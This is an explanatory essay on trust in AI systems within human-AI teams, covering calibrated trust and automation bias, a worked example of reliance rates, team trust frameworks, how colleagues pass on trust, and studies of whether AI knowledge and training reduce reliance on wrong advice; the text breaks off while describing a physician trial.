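# Human-AI team trust: how organisational readiness and responsible innovation shape trust in AI systems

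## What trust in an AI system means, and when it is warranted

Human-AI team trust is the trust that people place in the AI systems they work with, and in the colleagues and institutions around those systems. A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that share a goal and depend on each other's work, such as a hospital ward and the software that monitors its patients' vital signs. Research on trust in machines goes back to the 1980s, and most of it concerns one person and one machine. In a workplace, though, an employer chooses the system, colleagues praise it or complain about it, and someone decides how much training to provide for it. Two ideas from outside AI research help describe the employer's part. Organisational readiness is how committed an organisation's members are to a change and how able they are to carry it out. Responsible innovation is the practice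 of anticipating a technology's effects, examining one's own assumptions, involving the people affected and changing course in response.

Suppose software alerts a nurse on a night shift that a patient is likely to deteriorate within hours. The patient looks fine, but the nurse calls a doctor anyway. The nurse may trust the software, or may know almost nothing about it and act because a senior colleague vouches for it. Or the nurse may trust the team to handle a false alarm without fuss, or the hospital to install only software that works. Any one of these kinds of trust can be misplaced even if the others are not. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, point out that someone can distrust a hospital and still trust one physician in it. AI adds more things to trust, since a person can trust a single output, the tool that produced it, the developers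 or the company that sells it.

### Trust and the qualities that justify it

One of the most widely cited definitions of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and trusts them whether or not monitoring or control is possible. Someone with nothing to lose has no need of trust. Vulnerability also distinguishes trust from predictability. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, but this makes them less willing to bring any.

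Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trusted party that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Mayer and colleagues sorted these qualities into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adhering to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. For example, a potential mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior employee who is deciding whether to admit a mistake.

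Ability is easy to apply to software. Benevolence and integrity are harder, because a program that scores vital signs has no intentions of its own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, replaces the three with performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliably the system does its job, process is whether its algorithms suit the situation, and purpose is why it was built and whether people are using it for that. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explains that judging a system's purpose stands in for judging its designer's benevolence, so a nurse who asks what an alert is for is also asking about the people who designed it.

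Some philosophers would stop talking about trust in AI. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue that people can be betrayed by someone they trust but only disappointed by something they rely on, and that a program has no will and cannot answer for its conduct. On their view, people rely on AI systems and should reserve trust for the designers, developers and deployers. Mayer and colleagues also had in mind a trusted party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues are convincing about answerability, since when an alert is wrong, someone at the hospital or the vendor owes the nurse an explanation. Their argument proves less about psychology, because Lee and See collected evidence that people respond to machines socially, and a person can be more or less willing to depend on a machine that might err. In this thinner sense, trust in an AI system is a willingness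 to be vulnerable to what the system does.

### Trusting and relying

Reliance is the observable act of following or using a system's output. Lee and See placed it at the end of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. They treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer treated trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention, but on either account other factors can prevent trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

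People also rely on things they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option. On a hospital ward, the most likely cause is a protocol. If the rules require nurses to call the doctor after every alert, a nurse who thinks the software is bad will still rely on it.

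Studies also find that trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about trusting and relying on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for 18% of the variation. Lee and See report that participants in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more often. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time constraints, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. A hospital that counts how often its staff act on alerts is therefore measuring reliance, and learns rather little about whether they trust the system.

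Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do on the task at hand. Lee and See called trust that exceeds this level overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, and they linked overtrust to misuse of automation and distrust to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

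Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in particular cases. Lee and See added resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions and times. For example, if the ward's software does well on patients with pneumonia and badly on patients who have just had surgery, a nurse who trusts all its alerts moderately will have the right level of trust on average, but too little for the pneumonia patients and too much for the surgical patients.

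Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to early studies in which users of computerised decision aids followed advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. A nurse might show this bias by treating a healthy patient because of an alert, or by overlooking a sick one because no alert came. One experiment that Lee and See cite suggests that people with a trusting disposition are not more prone to this bias. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) had people monitor automation whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

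### A hundred cases

If trust can be too high, increasing it cannot be the goal in itself. For example, suppose a person judges 100 cases and gives a first answer to each before seeing the AI's. The person's first answer is right in 70 cases and the AI's answer is right in 85. Both are right in 60 cases, only the person in 10, only the AI in 25, and neither in 5.

If people keep an answer the AI confirms, and nobody finds the right answer when both are wrong, the final answer will be right in the 60 cases where both are right and wrong in the 5 where both are wrong. The outcome then depends on the other 35, where exactly one party is right and the person has to choose.

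| User | Adopts the AI's right answer (of 25) | Keeps own right answer (of 10) | Right in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Sceptical | 10 | 9 | 79 |
| Always follows the AI | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Trusting | 24 | 2 | 86 |
| Discriminating | 20 | 8 | 88 |

Schemmer and colleagues turn counts like these into two rates. Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm. Cases of agreement drop out, because nobody can tell from them who relied on whom. The trusting user scores 24/25, or 96%, on the first rate and 2/10, or 20%, on the second. The sceptic scores 40% and 90%, and the discriminating user 80% on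 both. The number of right answers is then

60 + 25 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance).

Under that formula, the discriminating user, who is much better at telling good advice from bad, gets two more cases in a hundred right than someone who simply trusts the system. Someone who simply trusts it gets seven more right than a sceptic. When the system is this much better than the person, most of the benefit comes from following its advice rather than from checking it carefully.

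People should not simply be taught to trust the AI, mainly because the result depends on how often the person and the AI are each right. Suppose the 25 and the 10 were swapped, so that the person was right in 85 cases and the AI in 70, and everyone kept the same habits. The trusting user would fall to about 75 correct cases, the sceptic would rise to between 86 and 87, and the discriminating user would stay at 88. People seldom know for certain which of these situations they are in, and a system can move from one to the other when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data.

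The two users also differ in the kinds of errors they make. The trusting user makes 14 errors, 8 of them by abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. The discriminating user makes 12, only 2 of them in that way. When abandoning a right answer does more harm than ignoring good advice, the difference of two errors in the totals greatly understates the benefit of telling good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues say that reliance is appropriate when the joint result beats both the person alone and the AI alone. This standard is too generous, because the trusting user passes it, 86 against 85, despite deferring to the AI in eight of the ten cases where the user was right and the AI wrong. In the stricter sense, appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, and the two rates measure how far each user falls short.

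Adding the rates together helps separate willingness to follow advice from skill in judging it. Anyone who followed the AI at random, in whatever fixed share of cases, would have rates that sum to 100%. The sceptic's rates sum to 130%, the trusting user's to 116% and the discriminating user's to 160%. By this measure, the trusting user is slightly worse than the sceptic at telling good advice from bad, yet gets seven more cases right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy in this way, solely by making people follow more recommendations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises the distinction by measuring the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell the signals apart.

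Real participants have done worse than any of the three invented users. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's right answer in 30% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own right answer in 72% of the cases where the advice was wrong. It is doubtful that the 72% shows people could recognise wrong advice, as the paper suggests, because the same group also kept its wrong answers 70% of the time when the advice was right. These rates are about what we would expect if people's decisions to switch were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

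A second group saw highlights on the words that had driven the classifier's verdict. Its switching rate was 39%, a borderline significant difference from the first group, and its holding rate was similar, at 69%. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the explanations apparently changed what people did without changing how much they said they trusted the system. Advice did not make either group significantly more accurate than people were alone. In a later study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

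Measuring these rates requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many workplaces the advice arrives with the case, so there is no independent first answer. People may also anchor on their first answer, which could partly explain why participants in the hotel experiment stuck with theirs. Because the method makes everyone examine the case, it also misses the half of automation bias that consists of failing to check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found three main approaches and little research on how valid they are across domains.

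### What one person and one machine leave out

Trust in an AI system is warranted when the system has the qualities the task calls for and the person has grounds for thinking so. A nurse would find it hard to gather those grounds alone. The nurse and the software would give different answers, one right and one wrong, in only 35 of the hundred cases, and nobody on the ward tells the nurse afterwards which answer was correct. Most of what the nurse knows about the software's performance, process and purpose comes from other people.

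Lee and See described how organisations pass such knowledge on through reputation, gossip and formal roles. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Gossip can also mislead. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing. They also noted that trust in a supervisor rests on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in an organisation rests on how supportive and just it seems. The nurse may therefore have good reason to trust the colleague who recommends the alerts but no reason to trust the management that bought them.

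Lee and See (2004) found very little research on whether organisational and social influences shape trust in automation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a US expert committee concerned chiefly with military teams, found that research still neglected these factors, including how people negotiate and align their goals. It also found that researchers had defined trust so strictly that they considered only its effects on reliance and compliance. For example, when a system acts on wider information than people have, it may seem to be pursuing a different goal, and they may distrust it even though it performs well. These findings are expert judgment, and the committee labels much of them as such, but the research has not changed much since. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) still describes much of the literature as concerned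 with a single human and a single system. Researchers cannot observe team trust in such studies, because it is a state that a team's members share towards the team as a whole.

The National Academies committee also objected that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee better joint performance, quoting Chiou and Lee (2021), who reached that conclusion after reviewing conflicting results. One reason is that a person and a machine may succeed and fail on the same cases. If the AI is still right in 85 of the hundred cases, but those now include all 70 that the nurse gets right, a nurse who judges its advice perfectly will get 85 right, and so will one who follows it blindly. No adjustment to the nurse's trust can improve on that, but a nurse with different training or a system with different weaknesses might.

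Chiou and Lee also argue, in a point the committee took up, that relying on an AI system that does a task worse than a person would can still be right if it frees the person's attention for something more important. A nurse who can check every alert by hand with two patients cannot do so with twelve, and the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has.

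## How trust in an AI system spreads within a team

A nurse with twelve patients has little time to find out how good the ward's alert software is, so the nurse relies on colleagues' reactions. The nurse's trust in the software rises when a senior colleague says the alerts caught two bad cases last month and falls when the doctor sighs at each new alert, although the software has not changed. Explaining these changes requires looking at the whole team, including how much its members trust each other.

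### Who trusts whom

*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) defines a human-AI team as one whose members share a common goal, have interdependent tasks and hold different roles within a larger organisation. Each AI in the team must also be an agent, meaning a program that perceives and acts in its surroundings and is at least partly autonomous. Team trust is trust in the whole team, including the AI, and it can differ from trust in individual members. For example, a nurse may trust every colleague on the shift but doubt that they will coordinate properly when two patients deteriorate at once.

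Whether software that only sends alerts belongs to such a team is debatable. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, object that definitions of this kind do not help a researcher tell an AI teammate from a tool. Researchers have used the term "human-AI team" for a person and a face-recognition system that admit staff to a restricted building, and also for two people and an AI on an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, who talks to whom and how long the team lasts, and found five types of team. The label matters less for the spread of trust, since people can pass on an opinion of a tool as easily as an opinion of a teammate.

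If the ward team consists of a nurse, a senior nurse, a doctor and the AI software, each of the four can trust or distrust the other three, which makes twelve directed relations. Only three of these run from a person to the AI, while six run between people and three run from the AI to a person. In a team of n people and one AI, n of the n(n + 1) relations are a person's trust in the AI, so their share shrinks as more people join.

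The three trust relationships that start from the AI are trust only in a loose sense. Ulfert and colleagues describe an AI agent's trust as a variable, such as a number or a probability that the system computes from past performance. This variable can still matter to the team. In their example, an AI has to estimate which nurse is still fit to do the task in an emergency after a night shift.

In their framework, members form trust in pairs within the team and in the team as a whole, as well as in individuals. For example, the nurse may trust the doctor and trust the software, but not the doctor's use of the software, because the doctor approves whatever it recommends.

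At each level, trust has two parts, which Ulfert and colleagues write as beliefs. With m for the member who holds the belief and x for the individual, pair or team it concerns, they are:

- Bₘ(TW(x)), what m believes about the trustworthiness of x, meaning its ability, benevolence and integrity
- Bₘ(TR(x)), what m believes about the trust relationship with x or within x

The subscript is useful because two team members can hold different beliefs about the same thing. If the doctor ignores the alerts and the nurse follows them, the notation separates two possible causes. They may disagree about how good the software is, or they may agree on that but see their own relationship to it differently. A hospital that sends both on the same training course would be treating the two causes as one problem.

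Even in the four-member ward team, each member can hold beliefs about three other individuals, six pairs and the whole team. That makes 40 relations of trust and, at two beliefs each, 80 beliefs. No study is likely to measure them all. Most of the framework's propositions define what trust consists of. An experiment could contradict only two: that trust in individuals and pairs affects team trust, and that a member's trust in pairs the member does not belong to also affects it. Ulfert and colleagues do not predict how strong either effect is, and they leave out how trust changes over time and how the organisation's culture affects it.

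A search for research on mutual or team trust in human-AI teams found 186 articles, but only four met the inclusion criteria. Only two of those were experiments, and both measured how individual members saw a teammate or the team.

### An AI teammate played by a person

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, tested whether people trust a teammate less when it is an AI, and whether this in turn lowers their trust in the team. They asked university students to design a fitness app for students and people over 65. In the first experiment, 247 pairs, each with a designer and a software developer, discussed the app by text chat and chose one of three options for each of its six functions. Each person had facts that the other lacked, so they had to share information to choose well. The second experiment added a marketing expert, making 106 teams of three. The final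 samples add up to 812 people, although the paper's abstract gives 828.

In about half the teams, Georganta and Ulfert told everyone that the software developer was an AI, but another student actually played the part. They chose this method, known as a Wizard of Oz design, because chatbots at the time could not hold a natural conversation. Developers in both kinds of team practised the same rules for chatting, such as sticking to the facts and avoiding emotion. The designers therefore saw roughly the same behaviour in both conditions and differed mainly in whether they believed the developer was an AI.

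In the pairs, designers with a supposed AI partner rated it 0.19 points less trustworthy on a five-point scale, which lowered their trust in it. Georganta and Ulfert had also expected designers to trust an AI partner less because it seemed less similar to them, but this effect was not significant. The two kinds of pair did equally well at the task. In the teams of three, having an AI teammate did not significantly affect team trust, either directly or through trust in the teammate.

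Both experiments separated cognitive trust, which rests on a teammate's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on closeness.

| Who rated whom, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Human-AI teams | All-human teams | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: designer's cognitive trust in developer | 3.95 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Pairs: designer's affective trust in developer | 3.40 | 3.51 | No |
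| Pairs: designer's trust in the team | 3.80 | 4.00 | No (p = 0.061) |
| Pairs: developer's trust in designer | 3.57 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Threes: others' cognitive trust in developer | 3.93 | 3.95 | No |
| Threes: others' affective trust in developer | 3.21 | 3.44 | No (p = 0.097) |

The result for pairs is fragile. The effect through perceived trustworthiness was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to just below zero. The raw correlation between having an AI partner and perceived trustworthiness was only 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with a real drop.

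The fourth row of the table shows that the students who played the AI trusted their partners less than the developers in all-human pairs did. Distrust of machines cannot explain this, because the students knew their partners were human. Perhaps conversation goes worse when one person pretends to be a machine and the other believes it. If so, this may also explain some of the designers' lower trust.

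Georganta and Ulfert suggest that organisations could start by introducing AI into teams with at least two people. A second person might make the AI seem less strange, but their experiments do not show that adding one helps. The gap in cognitive trust was 0.30 points in pairs and 0.02 in threes, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between those gaps is just short of conventional significance. The gap in affective trust was larger in the teams of three. The second experiment was also more likely to miss a small effect, because it had 106 teams instead of 247.

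The second experiment also may not have captured a shared state. Georganta and Ulfert averaged the answers of the marketing expert and the designer to get one figure for each team. Only about 11% of the variation in team trust lay between teams, and that share was not significantly different from zero, so two members of the same team agreed about their team hardly more than two people from different teams would have. The researchers relied on another index that showed high agreement, but it tends to be high whenever nearly everyone gives similar scores. Most people did, as team trust averaged 4.25 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The teams chatted for 46 minutes at most, which may be too short for strangers to develop a common view of their team.

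The main limitation of these experiments is that a student played the AI. A student makes a student's mistakes, not the kind that make real systems hard to judge, such as confident answers that are completely wrong. The experiments therefore measured how people respond to a competent human teammate labelled "AI". The results are useful for understanding the first day of a deployment, when staff may have only the label to go on, but much less so for the sixth month, when they have seen the system fail.

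Even the effect of calling a teammate an AI is unsettled. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people to respond to a scenario about a new teammate. Affective trust was lower for an AI than for a human, while cognitive trust did not differ, the reverse of the result in the pairs. Lower perceived trustworthiness is the more consistent finding because it appeared in both studies, though the reservations above still apply.

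### Borrowing a colleague's trust

When a team consists of one person and an AI, no other teammate can influence what the person thinks of the AI. Erengin, Briker and de Jong (2025), in *You, Me, and the AI*, studied what happens when there is a third party. They first ran an online experiment in which people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of an AI without a body. They then ran an observational study, with money at stake, of how people behaved towards an AI with a body.

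In both studies, the more a human teammate trusted the AI, the more the participant trusted it. This relationship was strong, but it disappeared when participants saw the teammate as less trustworthy. In Hustinx Stichting's *Roman Briker*, a 2025 interview, Briker explains that a colleague's confidence in AI carries over especially when people find the colleague nice, smart or helpful.

Influence between teammates explains the observational study's results better than shared experience alone. Two people who watch the same machine do well may both come to trust it without influencing each other, but then their trust should match whether or not one trusts the other. Shared experience does not readily explain why the match disappears when a participant doubts the teammate.

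Ulfert and colleagues' framework left open whether a nurse's distrust of an AI would affect a doctor's trust in it. Erengin and colleagues show that it can, and that the effect depends on one of the six relations between people. Hospital staff could therefore lose trust in software because the person chosen to recommend it is unpopular.

Whether people should adopt a colleague's trust in this way depends on what the colleague knows. Suppose the nurse thinks the software is equally likely to be good or bad for the ward's patients. One colleague has followed up enough alerts to judge this correctly 80% of the time, whether the software is good or bad. If that colleague praises the software, the nurse should be 80% confident that it is good. The nurse might need months to learn as much alone. Another colleague has seen only the vendor's presentation and would praise the software either way.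 That colleague's praise may sound just as sincere, but it should leave the nurse at 50%.

Misplaced trust is more likely when colleagues repeat each other's opinions, because a nurse who hears three colleagues praise the software cannot tell from their praise alone whether each of them has checked it. If all three have followed up their own patients and make their mistakes independently, the odds that the software is good rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If only the first has checked and the other two are repeating that colleague's opinion, the nurse should still put the chance at 80%.

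Suppose the software is bad, and a colleague judging it independently has a 20% chance of praising it by mistake. Three colleagues judging it independently would all praise it less than 1% of the time, but if two of them only repeat what the first says, all three would praise it 20% of the time. The same applies to complaints, so one doctor's story about a false alarm can make a ward distrust a system that works.

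Studies by Erengin and colleagues show that people filter what they hear, but they seem to judge by how trustworthy a colleague is in general, even though ability is specific to a domain. A senior nurse who is excellent at the bedside may never have checked what happened after colleagues ignored an alert. Someone who has kept a careful tally of those outcomes may persuade nobody because the team finds them irritating. People would filter better if they asked colleagues how many alerts they had followed up, as well as what they thought of the software.

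Colleagues may also keep their experience to themselves. Briker says in the interview that at least half of people hide their use of AI at work or lie to colleagues about it, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. People also tend to think that they use AI properly but that others who use it are lazy or miss its errors. If the people with the most experience of a system talk about it least, the opinions that spread will come disproportionately from people who know less.

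Research on how trust spreads within human-AI teams is recent. The model of trust in the 2022 National Academies report covered two parties, leaving out larger groups and the spread of distrust through reputation. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (2025), Duan, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams about how trust and distrust pass between teammates. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compares friends with strangers, which makes sense if influence depends on what people already think of each other.

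*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) uses a design that helps separate social influence from shared experience. In a resource-allocation game, 42 participants worked with an AI and a confederate, a person whom the researchers had trained to express high, neutral or low trust. The confederate's stated opinion was scripted and did not depend on the AI's performance, so differences between the three groups can more safely be attributed to influence. The groups were small, about 14 people each if they were equal, so only large effects would show up reliably. The study looks for influence in how people adopt each other's words, and its title presents this imitation as a response to uncertainty. Managers may therefore find that a team that has begun to talk about a system in the same terms is unsure of it.

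### How much of the research is about teams

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) audits this literature. From 419 titles and abstracts, the researchers chose 86 papers to read in full, 74 of which had looked like direct or nearly direct evidence about people working with AI. After reading them, the researchers moved 36 out of that group. Sixteen helped to explain a mechanism but could not support the main claim, twelve were background or theory, and in eight it was unclear who had worked with whom. Four other papers were moved into the group.

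Research described in terms of teamwork may involve only one person and one AI. Shi and colleagues found 27 papers about such pairs, and 14 of them described their outcomes or claims in terms such as teamwork, collaboration or coordination. Of the 23 papers about several people working as peers, 20 did the same. A reviewer who searched for those terms would find both kinds of paper and might average their results.

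In one medical study, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. This is good evidence about how a doctor takes advice, but it could not show whether a nurse speaks up when a doctor and the AI agree. A second study could, because physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams.

Shi and colleagues want researchers to specify whether they are studying trust in the AI, another person, the mixed team or the organisation that uses the system. These kinds of trust may affect one another, but a measurement of one cannot substitute for a measurement of another. Finding that 50 endoscopists each trust an AI system does not show that a team of four would trust it, let alone that the four would trust each other's use of it. A review that pooled such studies of individuals could not support a conclusion that AI raises or lowers team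 trust.

The audit's other main finding is that only 20 of the 86 papers said who could see the AI's output. Most of the rest reported that an AI was visible without saying to whom. This omission affects what readers can conclude about how trust spreads. Team members who all see the output have the same evidence and may reach the same view separately, but if only one member sees it, the others can have formed their view of it only through that person. When a paper does not report who saw the output, readers cannot tell whether teammates trust an AI to a similar degree because they influenced each other or because they had the same experience of it. They also cannot tell whether several favourable opinions are separate pieces of evidence or a single one.

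Shi and colleagues chose papers to cover varied arrangements, so their counts are not estimates for the whole field. They counted words that the papers used, sometimes for things the papers didn't measure. Their categories also took some judgement. One pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in 9 of 16 papers and another pair in 7 of 15 before a lead researcher settled the disagreements, so some of the exact figures could change if another group repeated the work. The general point needs only a few clear cases, such as the two medical studies.

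The audit also contains an example of borrowed confidence. Shi and colleagues ran two language models twice each to classify the papers from their titles, other bibliographic details and, where available, abstracts. All four runs agreed on the human arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers conflicted with the full text. The runs agreed with each other more often than any of them agreed with the full reading. Like the nurse's three colleagues, they were not independent, because they all relied on much the same limited information.

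Shi and colleagues propose grouping findings by who has authority over the AI's output, who has which expertise, how long the relationship lasts, who sees the output and what is at stake. The experiments by Georganta and Ulfert involved students who met once as equals, shared a chat and could earn at most 18 euros. On a hospital ward, a doctor can overrule a nurse, the same people work together for years, and a patient may die. The finding that an AI teammate made no significant difference in teams of three therefore cannot be assumed to apply there.

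A hospital that wants to know whether its teams trust the alerts would have to ask several members of each team about the software and about one another. It would also have to record who sees each alert and who has ever checked what happened afterwards.

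## Team competence: what knowledge and training change

Some opinions about the ward's alert software are worth more than others, because some colleagues can tell a good alert from a bad one. Training is the obvious way to produce more such colleagues, on the belief that people who know more will trust a system more accurately. Whether they do depends on what they know. Team competence is the knowledge and skills with which a team uses, checks, builds or maintains an AI system, and it comes in at least five kinds:

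- Task skill is competence in the work itself. A nurse who has it can see that a patient is getting worse with or without software.
- General AI knowledge is understanding how such systems work, for example that a program trained on past patients may fail on patients unlike them.
- Knowledge of a system's errors concerns one product, such as knowing that the ward's software does badly on patients who have just had surgery.
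- Cross-checking is skill in checking one another's work, such as noticing that the doctor approved an alert without examining the patient.
- Engineering skill is what it takes to build and maintain the system, including noticing that its accuracy fell after the laboratory changed its equipment.

Not every team member needs all five kinds of knowledge, but one kind is a poor substitute for another. A nurse who can explain machine learning may not know which patients the ward's software gets wrong. People can also have one part of general AI knowledge without the others. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, reviewed 34 publications and found accounts of nursing students who could operate AI tools but could not combine the output with clinical reasoning about the patient.

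### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the role of general AI knowledge among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten aircraft. In most rounds, after the participant answered, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

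They also gave each person an AI background score between 0 and 1, which combined two quiz questions, familiarity (having heard or read about AI), and experience with programming and AI applications. The quiz counted for only a fifth of the score because just 25 people answered both questions correctly. A high score therefore reflected exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

People with the lowest scores switched after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

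The evidence for this is weaker than the three percentages suggest. They come from a fitted curve, and a rough calculation from the published coefficients puts the 16% at a background score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, a little under 0.9, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

A bigger problem is that the researchers counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches more often may be gullible or may be good at accepting help. Most participants needed help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn also looked separately at switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50%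 to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence on calibration than the curve, and it favours the common belief that knowing more helps.

The claim about moderate knowledge has nonetheless spread. In RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary for business leaders, Nelson Lim cites a study of clinical decision support in which people with moderate AI knowledge relied on it too much, while novices and experts were better calibrated. Lim does not name the study or its authors. The pattern closely resembles Horowitz and Kahn's curve, which is probably its source. If so, Lim describes an aircraft task as a clinical one, and describes novices as well calibrated when the researchers considered them too wary. A hospital should not base its training on this claim.

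Exposure to AI also affects whether people want it used at all. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. In the 2020 survey, high rather than low familiarity with AI was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, but no significant change in support for weapons. When the researchers split the familiarity scale into its parts, using AI was associated with more support for most of the applications, but answering quiz questions about it correctly was not associated with more support for any.

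Experience of handing over a task also seemed to matter. Over 60% of people who had used ride-sharing apps supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42% of those who never had. These figures measure support, and no respondent had to decide whether to follow a machine's advice. They do suggest that just using alert software could make hospital staff like the alerts more, without making them better at spotting false ones.

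### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public.

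Cadets had much higher AI background scores, but this does not seem to have protected them from following wrong advice. Once the researchers controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public, neither AI background nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and in working with AI made the difference. This may be true, but the study did not assign people to that training at random. The cadets also came from one selective American institution, received a little course credit for taking part and did the task three years after the public.

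Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever makes cadets resist bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. The counts do not support this conclusion. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45% of those rounds, there would be about 1,580 rounds with AI advice. The researchers' total is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. This flaw does not account for the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, because the cadets were right more often in practice and so probably had more right answers that wrong advice could change.

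### Twenty hours of training

A course could do better than casual exposure, since a teacher can show people how systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course in general AI knowledge. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

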